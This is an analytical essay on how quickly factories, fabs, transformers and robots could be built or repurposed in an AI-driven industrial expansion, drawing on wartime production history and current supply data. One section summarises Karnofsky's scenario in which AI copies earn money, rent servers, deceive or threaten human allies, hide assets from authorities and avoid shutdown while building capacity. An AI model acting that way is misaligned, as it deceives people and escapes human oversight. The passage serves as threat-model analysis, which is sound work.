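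American war industry took over existing factories. Carmakers stopped making cars in 1942, as Rumerman notes, and eventually made more than half of the country's aircraft engines. They brought managers, suppliers and trained workers, but often not the right machines. When Ford began making aircraft engines, it had only about a tenth of the tools it needed. The Detroit tank plant needed over 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised fixtures.

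Many workers were available too. War-related employment rose by about 13 million between 1940 and 1945, and about five million of those workers had been unemployed, according to The Week's *In a war on climate change, America can have solar panels*. Women took many of the other jobs. Most of the new workers had never built an aeroplane, so managers broke the work into simple steps and redesigned the tools, which often made the work faster for everyone. A country with full employment would have to take workers from other industries or use machines instead.

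Most of the designs were old by the time production peaked. Before June 1940, designers had already started on nearly every aircraft that the United States would make in large numbers during the war. It usually took two or three years to go from the start of design to the fifth finished plane, and more than another year to reach the 500th. The Liberty ship followed an old British design, and it used an outdated type of steam engine because the navy needed the factories that could make turbines. In both cases, planners got large numbers quickly by accepting designs that were less advanced than they could have been.

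Governments also changed the rules. Congress suspended a cap on profits from military aircraft contracts, and by March 1942 the official criteria for placing war contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price. The War Department's review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory" (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). In Memphis, by contrast, xAI went ahead under its own reading of the rules, and the county later required permits.

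Some builders overlapped steps that would normally follow one another. Chrysler's engineers laid out the tank plant while another team was still designing the tank, after the Army had decided that the model it first ordered was obsolete. The builders at Oak Ridge went further and were building K-25 before the barrier it needed existed. Overlapping steps shortens a project if the missing part arrives in time, but if it doesn't, the builders are left with an expensive plant that cannot run. The Manhattan Project limited that risk by paying for several methods at once, in case some failed.

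All this was wasteful. To avoid stopping the assembly lines for every design change, manufacturers sent finished planes to modification centres, which used between a quarter and half of all the labour that went into military aircraft. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours altering a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build. American manufacturing productivity as a whole was lower at the end of the war than in 1941. Crews of Liberty ships reported well over a thousand serious cracks in the welded hulls, and a few of the ships broke in two.

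### Learning and new machinery

Building a B-17 bomber took 55,000 hours of work in 1941 and 19,000 in 1944, according to Rumerman. Economists have long used such figures as evidence of learning by doing, which means that workers and managers get better at a job the more they do it. If that is the main reason the hours fell, even a brilliant planner might have to build many planes slowly before building them quickly. But the hours could also have fallen because factories bought better machines, or because useful ideas spread from other industries.

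Lafond and colleagues try to separate the effect of experience from that of time with the formula

$$c = c_0\,Z^{-b}e^{-at}$$

Here *c* is the cost or labour needed per unit, *c*₀ is a constant, *Z* is the number of units made so far and *t* is time. The exponent *b* measures the effect of experience with that product, and *a* measures how fast costs fall over time regardless of experience. In peacetime the two effects are hard to tell apart, because production usually grows steadily, so experience and time increase together. During the war, however, output rose and fell with military needs. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the hours needed for each car kept falling.

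Across 152 data series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, each doubling of total production cut the labour per unit by an estimated 14%, and labour also fell by about 2% a month regardless of production. If a factory's total output grew a hundredfold in two years, experience would cut the labour per unit to 37% of its starting level and time would cut it to 59%. Together they would cut it to 22%. Time accounted for a third of the overall decline in these series, about 60% in a broader set of 523 military products, and 54% in data on contract prices. Products varied a great deal, and for some, experience made little difference.

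In these estimates, "experience" means anything that grows with production, which Lafond and colleagues say may include research as well as practice. The economist Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ships in 2001, using better records of the yards' machinery and other capital. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning by doing, and that output per worker rose mostly because of the added capital. He also found that the yards had gained some of their speed by letting quality fall.

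Thompson's result weakens the idea that people had to build hundreds of ships before they could build one quickly, so better thinking might have sped up the yards. But a yard that needs more cranes and welding machines has to wait until another factory has made them.

There was more room to improve management. In the wartime shipyards, the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard. Lafond and colleagues take this as a sign that management quality mattered. A planner who could have brought every yard up to the standard of the best would have produced more ships with much the same steel and cranes.

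### How much of the delay was avoidable?

People usually remember the crash programmes that worked. In 1917 Congress voted $640 million for military aircraft, and the government planned to build more than 20,000. When the First World War ended the following year, no combat plane of American design had reached the front. The American programme in the Second World War did succeed, but it looks much faster than it was when counted from Pearl Harbor, because it began earlier. The US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command traces its success to mobilisation planning that the Army and Navy started in 1920, after their experience in the previous war. Britain and France ordered thousands of American planes in 1938–40 and paid for new factory space, which by one estimate brought the expansion forward by a year.

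On the other hand, ordinary people ran all these programmes, and they lost a good deal of time to confusion. In the hundred days after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, the government ordered only 343, partly because Congress was still debating how to treat manufacturers' profits and taxes. The B-24 drawings Ford received covered only about 80% of the plane and often contradicted one another, so its staff replaced the 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000. An AI could probably have redrawn the bomber in days. It could also have warned Ford that soldiers would keep asking for changes, and planned a production line that could handle them. But it would still have had to wait for toolmakers to cut the steel dies, and many of the changes came from what crews learned in combat.

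Oak Ridge's third separation plant, S-50, suggests how much time a better decision could save. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing its method of separating uranium with heat for the Navy since 1941. The Manhattan Project's leaders gave it little attention because it could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb. In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, realised that feeding its slightly enriched uranium into the other plants could raise their output. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, approved a plant in June, and the first part was running 69 days after construction began in July. Groves later wrote that if he had seen the possibility sooner, he would have built a larger plant earlier, and that this would have noticeably affected uranium production in the summer of 1945.

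## What sets the shortest possible time to build a plant?

A large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity on the grid, takes about three months to make. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers faced an average wait of 128 weeks for one, according to a survey reported in Power Magazine. For about 115 of those weeks, nobody was making the transformer, mostly because the factory was busy with earlier orders.

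Buyers face a similar queue for many of the machines in a new plant. The builders also need permits, and they have to put up the building, install the machines and test them. Quoted construction lags usually combine all these delays. An AI planning a buildup would want to separate them, because a government can waive a permit and a rich customer can pay to skip a queue, but concrete still needs time to harden.

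### Waiting for a factory slot

If a factory has *B* machines on order and finishes *μ* of them a year, a new customer waits about *B*/*μ* years. With 250 transformers on order and 100 finished a year, the wait is two and a half years. A customer who pays enough can go to the front and wait three months, so an AI project that needs ten transformers could avoid nearly the whole queue. Everyone else then waits longer, because the factory makes no more transformers than before. A project that needs more transformers than all the world's factories can make would have to wait for new factories.

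Waiting times for equipment change quickly. The wait for a transformer grew from months in 2020 to two to four years by June 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a US government advisory council. In January 2026 the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, still put the wait at up to 40 months, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). But the wait for the smaller transformers that serve streets and buildings fell from over 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks in 2025, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*.

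Manufacturers could shorten the queues by building more factories, but they worry that demand will fall before the factories pay for themselves. According to Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the three largest makers of gas turbines expect to earn about $100 billion from turbines over five years but invest only about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid twice as much for those turbines, the extra money would cover 20 years of investment at the current rate. AI companies could afford this, since power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost. The new turbine factories would still take time to build.

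Slow negotiation causes some of the waiting. Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* describes an executive's complaint that companies still negotiate contracts and divide risk as they did when industry moved more slowly, even though a one-gigawatt AI data centre can earn an estimated $29 million a day. An AI could draft and compare such contracts in minutes, so it could remove this delay more easily than most, if the companies let it.

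### Waiting for permission

Chip factories, or fabs, show how much permission and local practice matter. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives estimates from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) averages the time from the start of construction to production for fabs completed in 2010–2020. The table gives both in months.

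| Place | Permits and design before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) | Construction to production, 2010–2020 (VerWey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 30 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | – |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | – |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| China | – | – | – | 22 |

An American fab takes 19 months longer to build than a Taiwanese one, according to Exyte's figures. Eight of those months pass before construction starts. Taiwan limits how long some approvals can take, which makes its permits faster and more predictable. The other 11 months come from construction, where Taiwanese crews work around the clock and have more practice. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz told an industry meeting that drawings in Taiwan leave out half of what Western builders expect to see, because the crews already know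 it. An AI could supply the details those drawings omit, and bringing American builders and officials up to Taiwanese speed would halve the American schedule.

But the 19 months may be optimistic. Blaschitz's example was a single large fab that took about 20 months. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, allows two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to reach full output, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

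China built 95 fabs in 2010–2020, compared with 22 in the United States, but foreign companies owned most of the advanced ones in China. China could probably put up the building for a leading-edge fab about as quickly as Taiwan, but it cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns, which the most advanced chips require, because the Dutch government has not allowed their export.

An AI could write a permit application in an hour, but officials decide whether to approve it, and they may have good reasons to take their time. VerWey notes that environmental reviews protect neighbours from harm that companies do not always have a financial reason to prevent. A government that wanted plants built faster could drop the reviews without any help from AI, but that would put its people at greater risk of such harm.

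### Work that takes its own time

Damon Binder, whose estimate that an automated economy could double roughly every year appeared earlier, had to work out how long physical work takes without permits and queues. He has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*. For a transformer, he counts the three months of fabrication and leaves out the backlog. His other starting values include:

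| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Making steel | 3 days |
| Making aluminium or cement | 1 week |
| Most other manufacturing | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks |
| Growing cells for biological drugs | 30 to 60 days |
| Taking an advanced wafer through a fab | 90 days |
| Assembling an airframe | 9 to 12 months |
| Building a ship's hull | 12 months |

Binder then assumes that very capable AI removes all regulatory delay, runs robot crews day and night, and matches the fastest construction on record. Most production cycles shrink to a third of their present length, so a wafer takes 30 days. Commissioning, the testing and adjustment of a new plant before regular production, also takes about a third as long. Concrete curing and cell growth take as long as they do now. These shorter times are assumptions, and Binder used heavy AI assistance to write the appendices that contain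 them.

Concrete gains strength as cement reacts with water, and ordinary mixes take about a month to reach full strength. Builders can often start the next floor sooner, once the one below is strong enough, and crews repairing runways use special cements that can bear aircraft within hours. Those cements cost more and set so fast that large pours are difficult. Drying the heat-resistant lining of a furnace, called refractory, is harder to speed up. Operators have to warm a new lining slowly, over days or weeks, because trapped water can turn to steam and burst it.

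Some of the longer times in Binder's list are far above the physical minimum. Wartime shipyards, for example, eventually built simple Liberty ships in about 42 days each. A long build time also does not have to mean low output, since a factory that takes a year to build each airframe can finish one a day if it has 365 under way.

Much of a wafer's 90 days is also waiting. Fabs keep their expensive machines busy, so wafers queue at one machine after another. In the simplest model of a queue, if a machine is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times as long as the processing. The average wait is therefore nine times the processing time on a machine that is busy 90% of the time, and equal to it on one that is busy 50% of the time. Fabs already get urgent batches through in roughly half the usual time by letting them skip the queues. A fab that ran half empty could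 move every wafer that quickly, but it would finish far fewer of them. An AI might accept the lower output while learning to make a new chip, because it would get results sooner.

### A chip fab from start to output

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began construction in April 2021. Crews started with the foundations, steel frame and outer walls, then put in the power, pipes and cleanroom, and finally connected the production tools. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes this as the company's normal order of work. The phases can overlap only a little, because crews can't keep a room clean until it has a roof, or safely install delicate tools until it is clean.

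The first tools arrived in December 2022, and commercial production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. The building and its services therefore took about 20 months, and installing the tools and getting them to make good chips took another two years. TSMC lost part of those two years because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing such tools.

TSMC's second Arizona fab also has a long gap between construction and output. The company reported in April 2026 that construction was complete, but it plans to start moving in the tools only in the fourth quarter (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Volume production is due in the second half of 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab at the site on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date for it (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*).

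Leading-edge fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, and ASML can make around 65 a year, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States. Delivery takes 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four or five of those months, and setting the machine up in the fab takes a few more.

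Waiting for the machines may not delay a builder who orders them on the day construction starts, because the building takes at least as long. TSMC's finance chief said in July 2026 that he expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An AI that suddenly wanted ten times as many fabs could not rely on such planning. If each fab needed 15 EUV machines, ASML's whole yearly output would equip only four fabs. An analyst on the same call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion for 2028, so even a manufacturer with eager customers needs well over a year to add capacity.

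Once the tools are running, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese fabs, but this is weak evidence of how fast the engineers there learned. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had already used the process in Taiwan for more than two years, and that the first Arizona chips were small, at around 100 square millimetres. Some chips made in Taiwan were nearly 800 square millimetres. At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield formula given earlier predicts that 90% of the small chips would work but only 45% of the large ones.

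Raising the yield of a new process has historically taken one to two years, according to the Samsung engineer. Fabs start and finish batches constantly, but if each wafer takes 90 days to make, engineers must wait that long to see the full effect of a change. In two years they can complete only about eight rounds in a row. Testing a few steps separately gives an answer sooner, but a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. If wafers took 30 days, as Binder assumes, eight rounds would take about eight months. Better analysis could also reduce the number of rounds.

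TSMC told investors that developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high output now takes five to seven years in total. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that neither money nor government support could replace this work. Wei has an interest in persuading customers and investors that rivals can't catch up quickly, but TSMC's schedules support much of what he said. In July the company raised its 2026 investment budget from a maximum of $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion, yet Wei was still struggling to close the gap between supply and demand.

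The Samsung engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer calls this a guess, but it is a reasonable one for fabs already under construction, because little in their buildings and tools can still be redesigned. Over a longer period, the AI could help ASML's suppliers expand or find a way to make chips with fewer EUV machines. The engineer concedes that either breakthrough would change the forecast.

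### Factories for robots

Robot factories are less demanding. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money, a new robot factory in China could be ready in six to nine months, though similar factories there usually take 10 to 12. The short end of that range is based largely on Tesla's Shanghai plant. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but car companies can retool an existing plant in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles.

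To make ten million humanoid robots a year, manufacturers would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and around 40,000 construction workers to build them. With enough workers and machines, all 20 could be built at the same time, so the first robots would arrive as soon as if only one were built. But if demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity before they could greatly increase output.

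The factories would also need parts. Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world could make each year if robot makers bought the entire current output of each component:

| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
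| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Other industries need reducers too, so the practical limit is lower. Robots with more dexterous hands could also need three times as many, although software can sometimes enable simple grippers to do precise work.

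Production of reducers should be able to grow much faster than production of EUV machines, because reducers need no cleanrooms and are made to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. They assume throughout that human engineers and managers run the expansion.

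### When more workers stop helping

A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. Completing 35 million hours in 13 months of day-and-night construction requires about 3,700 people working at any moment. Completing them in one month would require about 48,000. The cleanroom covers about 40,000 square metres, so if all of them worked there at once, each would have less than a square metre. Robots also need room, as do the cranes and pallets that carry their materials.

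Crowding can cancel the benefit of extra crews completely. Suppose every crew on a site makes all the crews 1% less productive, by blocking a corridor or occupying a crane. The work that *n* crews get done is then proportional to

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{100}\right)$$

Suppose each crew on a site lowers every crew's output by 1% of its uncrowded level. Total output then peaks at 50 crews, and 80 crews get no more done than 20. The 1% is invented, and a better scheduler could reduce it by keeping crews out of one another's way. But no scheduler can overlap steps that must be done in order, such as laying a pipe, pressure-testing it and then closing the wall around it.

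Builders can relieve the crowding by building large sections of the plant elsewhere. While one crew waits for the foundations to harden, others in a distant workshop can weld pipes, wire pumps and test them, so steps that used to happen in sequence happen at the same time. A fab has around 2,000 production tools with about 50 connections each, so there is a lot of this work to move. But the designers have to settle every dimension early, because if a pipe misses its flange by ten centimetres, workers have to cut and weld it on the crowded site. The workshops also need their own workers and machines.

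Building the same plant again also saves time because the engineers have already finished the drawings, the buyers can order machines in bulk, and the crews have met most of the problems before. In Arizona, TSMC gives each fab its own building and utility plant but shares the main services across the site. It also brought in contractors who had built its fabs in Taiwan. Blaschitz recommends testing a detailed digital model of a fab before construction, so that builders find clashes and faulty controls while these are still cheap to fix.

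Chip companies can't always reuse a plant design, because their products change quickly. An engineer at the design firm Page told Bisnow that the companies start some plants "before they even realize exactly what they're going to be building". An AI that could decide sooner what to make would help, though it might also keep finding better chips and asking for changes.

Transformers change far less, yet *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large ones from each design. Smaller distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 configurations. If electricity companies agreed on a few standard designs, manufacturers could build transformers before anyone ordered them, and a new plant could take one from stock. Someone would still have to move it to the site, and the largest weigh about 400 tons.

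## What could be done with the machines and workers that already exist?

Construction delays affect only things that still have to be built. An AI with money could hire a machine shop this afternoon that already has lathes, power and permits. It could also rent computers, pay a freight company or persuade the owner of an empty warehouse to lease it. Anyone who hopes that slow construction will hold back a superior intelligence has to account for how much physical capacity is already for hire.

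Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems try together to overpower humanity, and asks whether they could. They need not be cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and bases his figures on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore supply

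$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of the system's work, or 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces.

These copies could earn money from trading and research, use it to rent more servers, and win human allies through promises, deception or threats. The allies could hold property in their own names, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they could not touch anything here.

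The copies would probably earn less than their number suggests, since a million traders looking for the same bargains would soon use them up. Karnofsky's AIs also go on to build factories and military equipment. This takes time, so hired property and allies would mainly help them avoid being shut down while they build. But in the scenario he considers most likely, they might have less to build, because companies and governments may already have put AI in charge of many cars, robots and military drones. The time needed to build those machines would then have passed before any conflict began.

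### Human hands under AI direction

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with a stage in which AI directs human workers. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI would watch them work and advise each one in real time. It would use the same data to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This doesn't require better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before robot factories. They tentatively estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and Forethought's summary says this could happen within a few years.

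| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers could move to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which they round to 10.

To reach the factor of 2 for better workers, ordinary people would have to perform about as well as exceptional ones. The figure comes from studies in which the output of workers in the same job has a standard deviation of at least 20% of the average. Davidson and Hadshar use the output of a worker three standard deviations above the average, which is 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Part of that worker's advantage is knowledge,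 which an AI could pass on, but part is strength, eyesight and manual skill. When a software company gave some of its roughly 5,000 customer-support agents suggestions from an early language model, those agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. A much better AI should raise output more, though a worker on an assembly line can't go faster than the line.

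The factor of 3 for better-run firms is the weakest of the three estimates. Top firms also have better machines, better products and abler staff, and an AI can't give every firm the best machines by reorganising it. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed 35,000 American factories with the Census Bureau and found that management practices account for just over 20% of the variation in productivity. If better management closes a fifth of the proportional gap between average and top firms, the gain is 3^0.2, or about 1.25-fold. If the 20% is instead a share of the statistical variance, an equally large improvement in management gives 3^√0.2, or about 1.6-fold. The survey covered only structured practices, such as setting targets and monitoring results, so an AI might find gains elsewhere. It also found that 40% of the variation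 in management was between factories of the same firm, which suggests that companies that know how to run a factory well often fail to run all their factories that way.

There are enough people for the last factor. About 35 million Americans work in production, construction, repair and transport, and more than that work mainly at desks. Desk workers who moved into physical jobs would still need equipment and materials.

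The factors also don't simply multiply. Some top firms are productive because they employ the best workers, so the estimate partly counts the same gain twice. And twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times as much labour using the same machines. In the economy as a whole, labour accounts for roughly two thirds of costs. With an elasticity of substitution of ½, Amdahl's formula applies again, and output rises by a factor of

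$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2/3}{4}} = 2$$

With an elasticity of 1, it rises by 4^(2/3), or about 2.5. The table combines these results with the different estimates for better-run firms.

| Gain from better-run firms | If machines never limit output | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Davidson and Hadshar) | 12 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

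Night shifts would ease the limit set by machines, because a factory that runs one shift a day could run three. Even so, a three- to sixfold increase in output is easier to defend than a tenfold one. It would still be extraordinary, since the whole American economy grew by only about 75 percent between 1940 and 1944.

### Training, consent and the law

Some workers could take on new jobs quickly. Since the 1990s, warehouses have used headsets to tell workers which shelf to go to, and a new picker can start within days. An American electrician, by contrast, usually spends four or five years as an apprentice. An AI that watches through a camera and explains each step could make that apprenticeship much shorter, but a mistake with high voltage can kill the learner, so employers would need to be very sure the AI was reliable.

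Reorganising a whole industry has taken much longer. When French cotton spinners adopted machines during the Industrial Revolution, they had to move the work from people's homes into factories, and nobody knew how best to run one. Early mills differed greatly in productivity, and it took decades for the worst to disappear, as Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer found in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*. An AI that could see inside every mill would have spread the best methods much faster, but it would still have had to try out different arrangements with real spinners to learn which worked.

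Workers may also object to a machine that watches them all day. In Germany, an employer must involve the works council when introducing technology that monitors staff, and European Union law classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Higher pay would persuade many people to accept the monitoring, but a reader commenting on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, points out that even a superintelligence might struggle to work out how much a particular person would want to be paid to dig trenches.

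The podcast also discusses whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. They could order people into factories, but compulsion has a mixed record. From December 1943, Britain chose about one in ten of its young conscripts by lot and sent them to the coal mines after six weeks of training. Some went to prison rather than work there, and national coal output kept falling.

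### What robots can do now

If robots could do the work, an AI would not need anyone's consent. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. The company tried it with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

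The trial shows that a humanoid can do one useful job in a real factory. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts they counted or how fast the line was running, so outsiders cannot compare the robot with a worker. The model also had a few weeks of extra training before the trial. If the 96% success rate refers to single brackets, the robot would get all ten brackets in a set right only about two times in three.

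A robot's success at one job is also weak evidence that it can do another. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

General-purpose language models have had less practice controlling robots but are catching up fast. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well several models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then faced ten new scenes per task with only the notes and code it had written. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor every time. But in the models' 90 combined attempts, only five dishes ended up in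 the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

A simulation can't show how a model would cope with a slipping gripper or a worn gear. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and the model succeeded 41.2% of the time. Its predecessor had managed 19.6% two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Because the success rate doubled in two months, these results are a poor guide to what robots will be unable to do next year.

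Cost is also an obstacle. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes another test with real robots, in which the best language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if progress continues for a year at the pace seen since September, the best model will finish nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 each, though three months is a short period from which to project a year. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. At both the current and the projected figures, the computing alone costs more than $200 an hour, while an American labourer earns $13 to $26. Cheaper models could close that gap, but for now an AI that wants varied manual work done has good reason to hire people.

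### Capacity that is already in use

Most existing factories already make things for other customers. American manufacturers run at about three quarters of what the Federal Reserve counts as their capacity, so using the idle capacity would raise their output by about a third, if they could find the workers and materials. Beyond that, a new customer has to outbid an old one or buy the factory. The new owner may then need months to retool it, and the old customers will complain about losing their supplies.

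Binder's model of the American economy lets a planner demolish any existing capital and reuse a share of its value. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets, much of it in sectors such as housing and retail that a fast-growing automated economy would need less of. Even with an unrealistically high reusable share, energy production, the slowest essential sector to expand, doubled at most a few months sooner. People still need most of what the existing capital provides, and a house is little use for building factories. Running plants day and night helped far more, cutting the time needed for the first doubling by almost half.

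Existing factories still matter in this result, because the planner can use the output of every steel mill and machine shop from the first day. Only the extra gain from demolition is small. Binder also keeps people's consumption at its present level. A government could redirect much more if it were willing to cut consumption, as the United States did in 1942 when it stopped making cars so that the factories could make weapons.

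Existing machines and workers could most easily be switched to making a product that takes up only a small part of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar expect manufacturers to convert existing plants to make robots, with people helping, and to need new factories only later, when better technology has made them cheaper to build. This is compatible with Binder's finding, because a few converted car plants could make a lot of robots but would do little to help double the country's electricity supply.

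As long as the work needs people, they can refuse to do it. In May 1920 London dockers refused to load the freighter *Jolly George* because its cargo included arms for Poland's war against Soviet Russia, and the arms had to come off the ship. The dockers could refuse because they knew what was in the crates, but Karnofsky expects that some of the people who help the AIs he describes won't know whom they are helping.

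The young women who operated the uranium separators at Oak Ridge in 1944 did not know what they were making. They had been taught to watch the dials and turn the knobs, and few had any scientific training. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the plant, later recalled that the women won a production race he set up between them and the physicists who had developed the machines.

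## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

A country gains little from building twice as many factories if it can't find people to run them. Binder sees this as the main reason Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could do all physical work, factories could make their own workers, and the economy could grow by using its output to build more factories and robots.

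Imagine a tiny economy of this sort, with plenty of robots and only two kinds of plant, steel mills and machine shops. A new plant of either kind takes one load of steel and one set of machines. A mill makes three loads of steel a year, and a shop makes one and a half sets of machines. With 100 mills and 200 shops, the economy has just enough of both to build new plants at a rate of 300 a year. The new plants then start producing too, so growth compounds. If λ is the growth rate, the doubling time is

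$$\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}$$

Here λ is 1 a year, so the number of plants doubles about every eight months.

With 150 mills and 150 shops, the shops could equip only 225 new plants a year, and half the steelmaking capacity would stand idle. The best mix is one mill to every two shops. The growth rate it allows is called the *von Neumann growth rate*, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

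### From two plants to 398 industries

Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does this calculation for the United States. Every five years the American government surveys businesses about what they buy and from whom, and turns the answers into *input-output tables*. The entry for steel in car making, for example, shows how many dollars of steel go into each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

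Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 industries with data on the buildings and machines that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. If *x* lists what each industry produces in a year, steady growth at the rate λ requires

$$x = Ax + Dx + \lambda Bx$$

The first term, *Ax*, represents the goods that industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and λ*Bx* is the new equipment that every industry needs to keep growing. The largest λ for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation is the von Neumann growth rate. The calculation assumes that people consume nothing and that the country doesn't trade.

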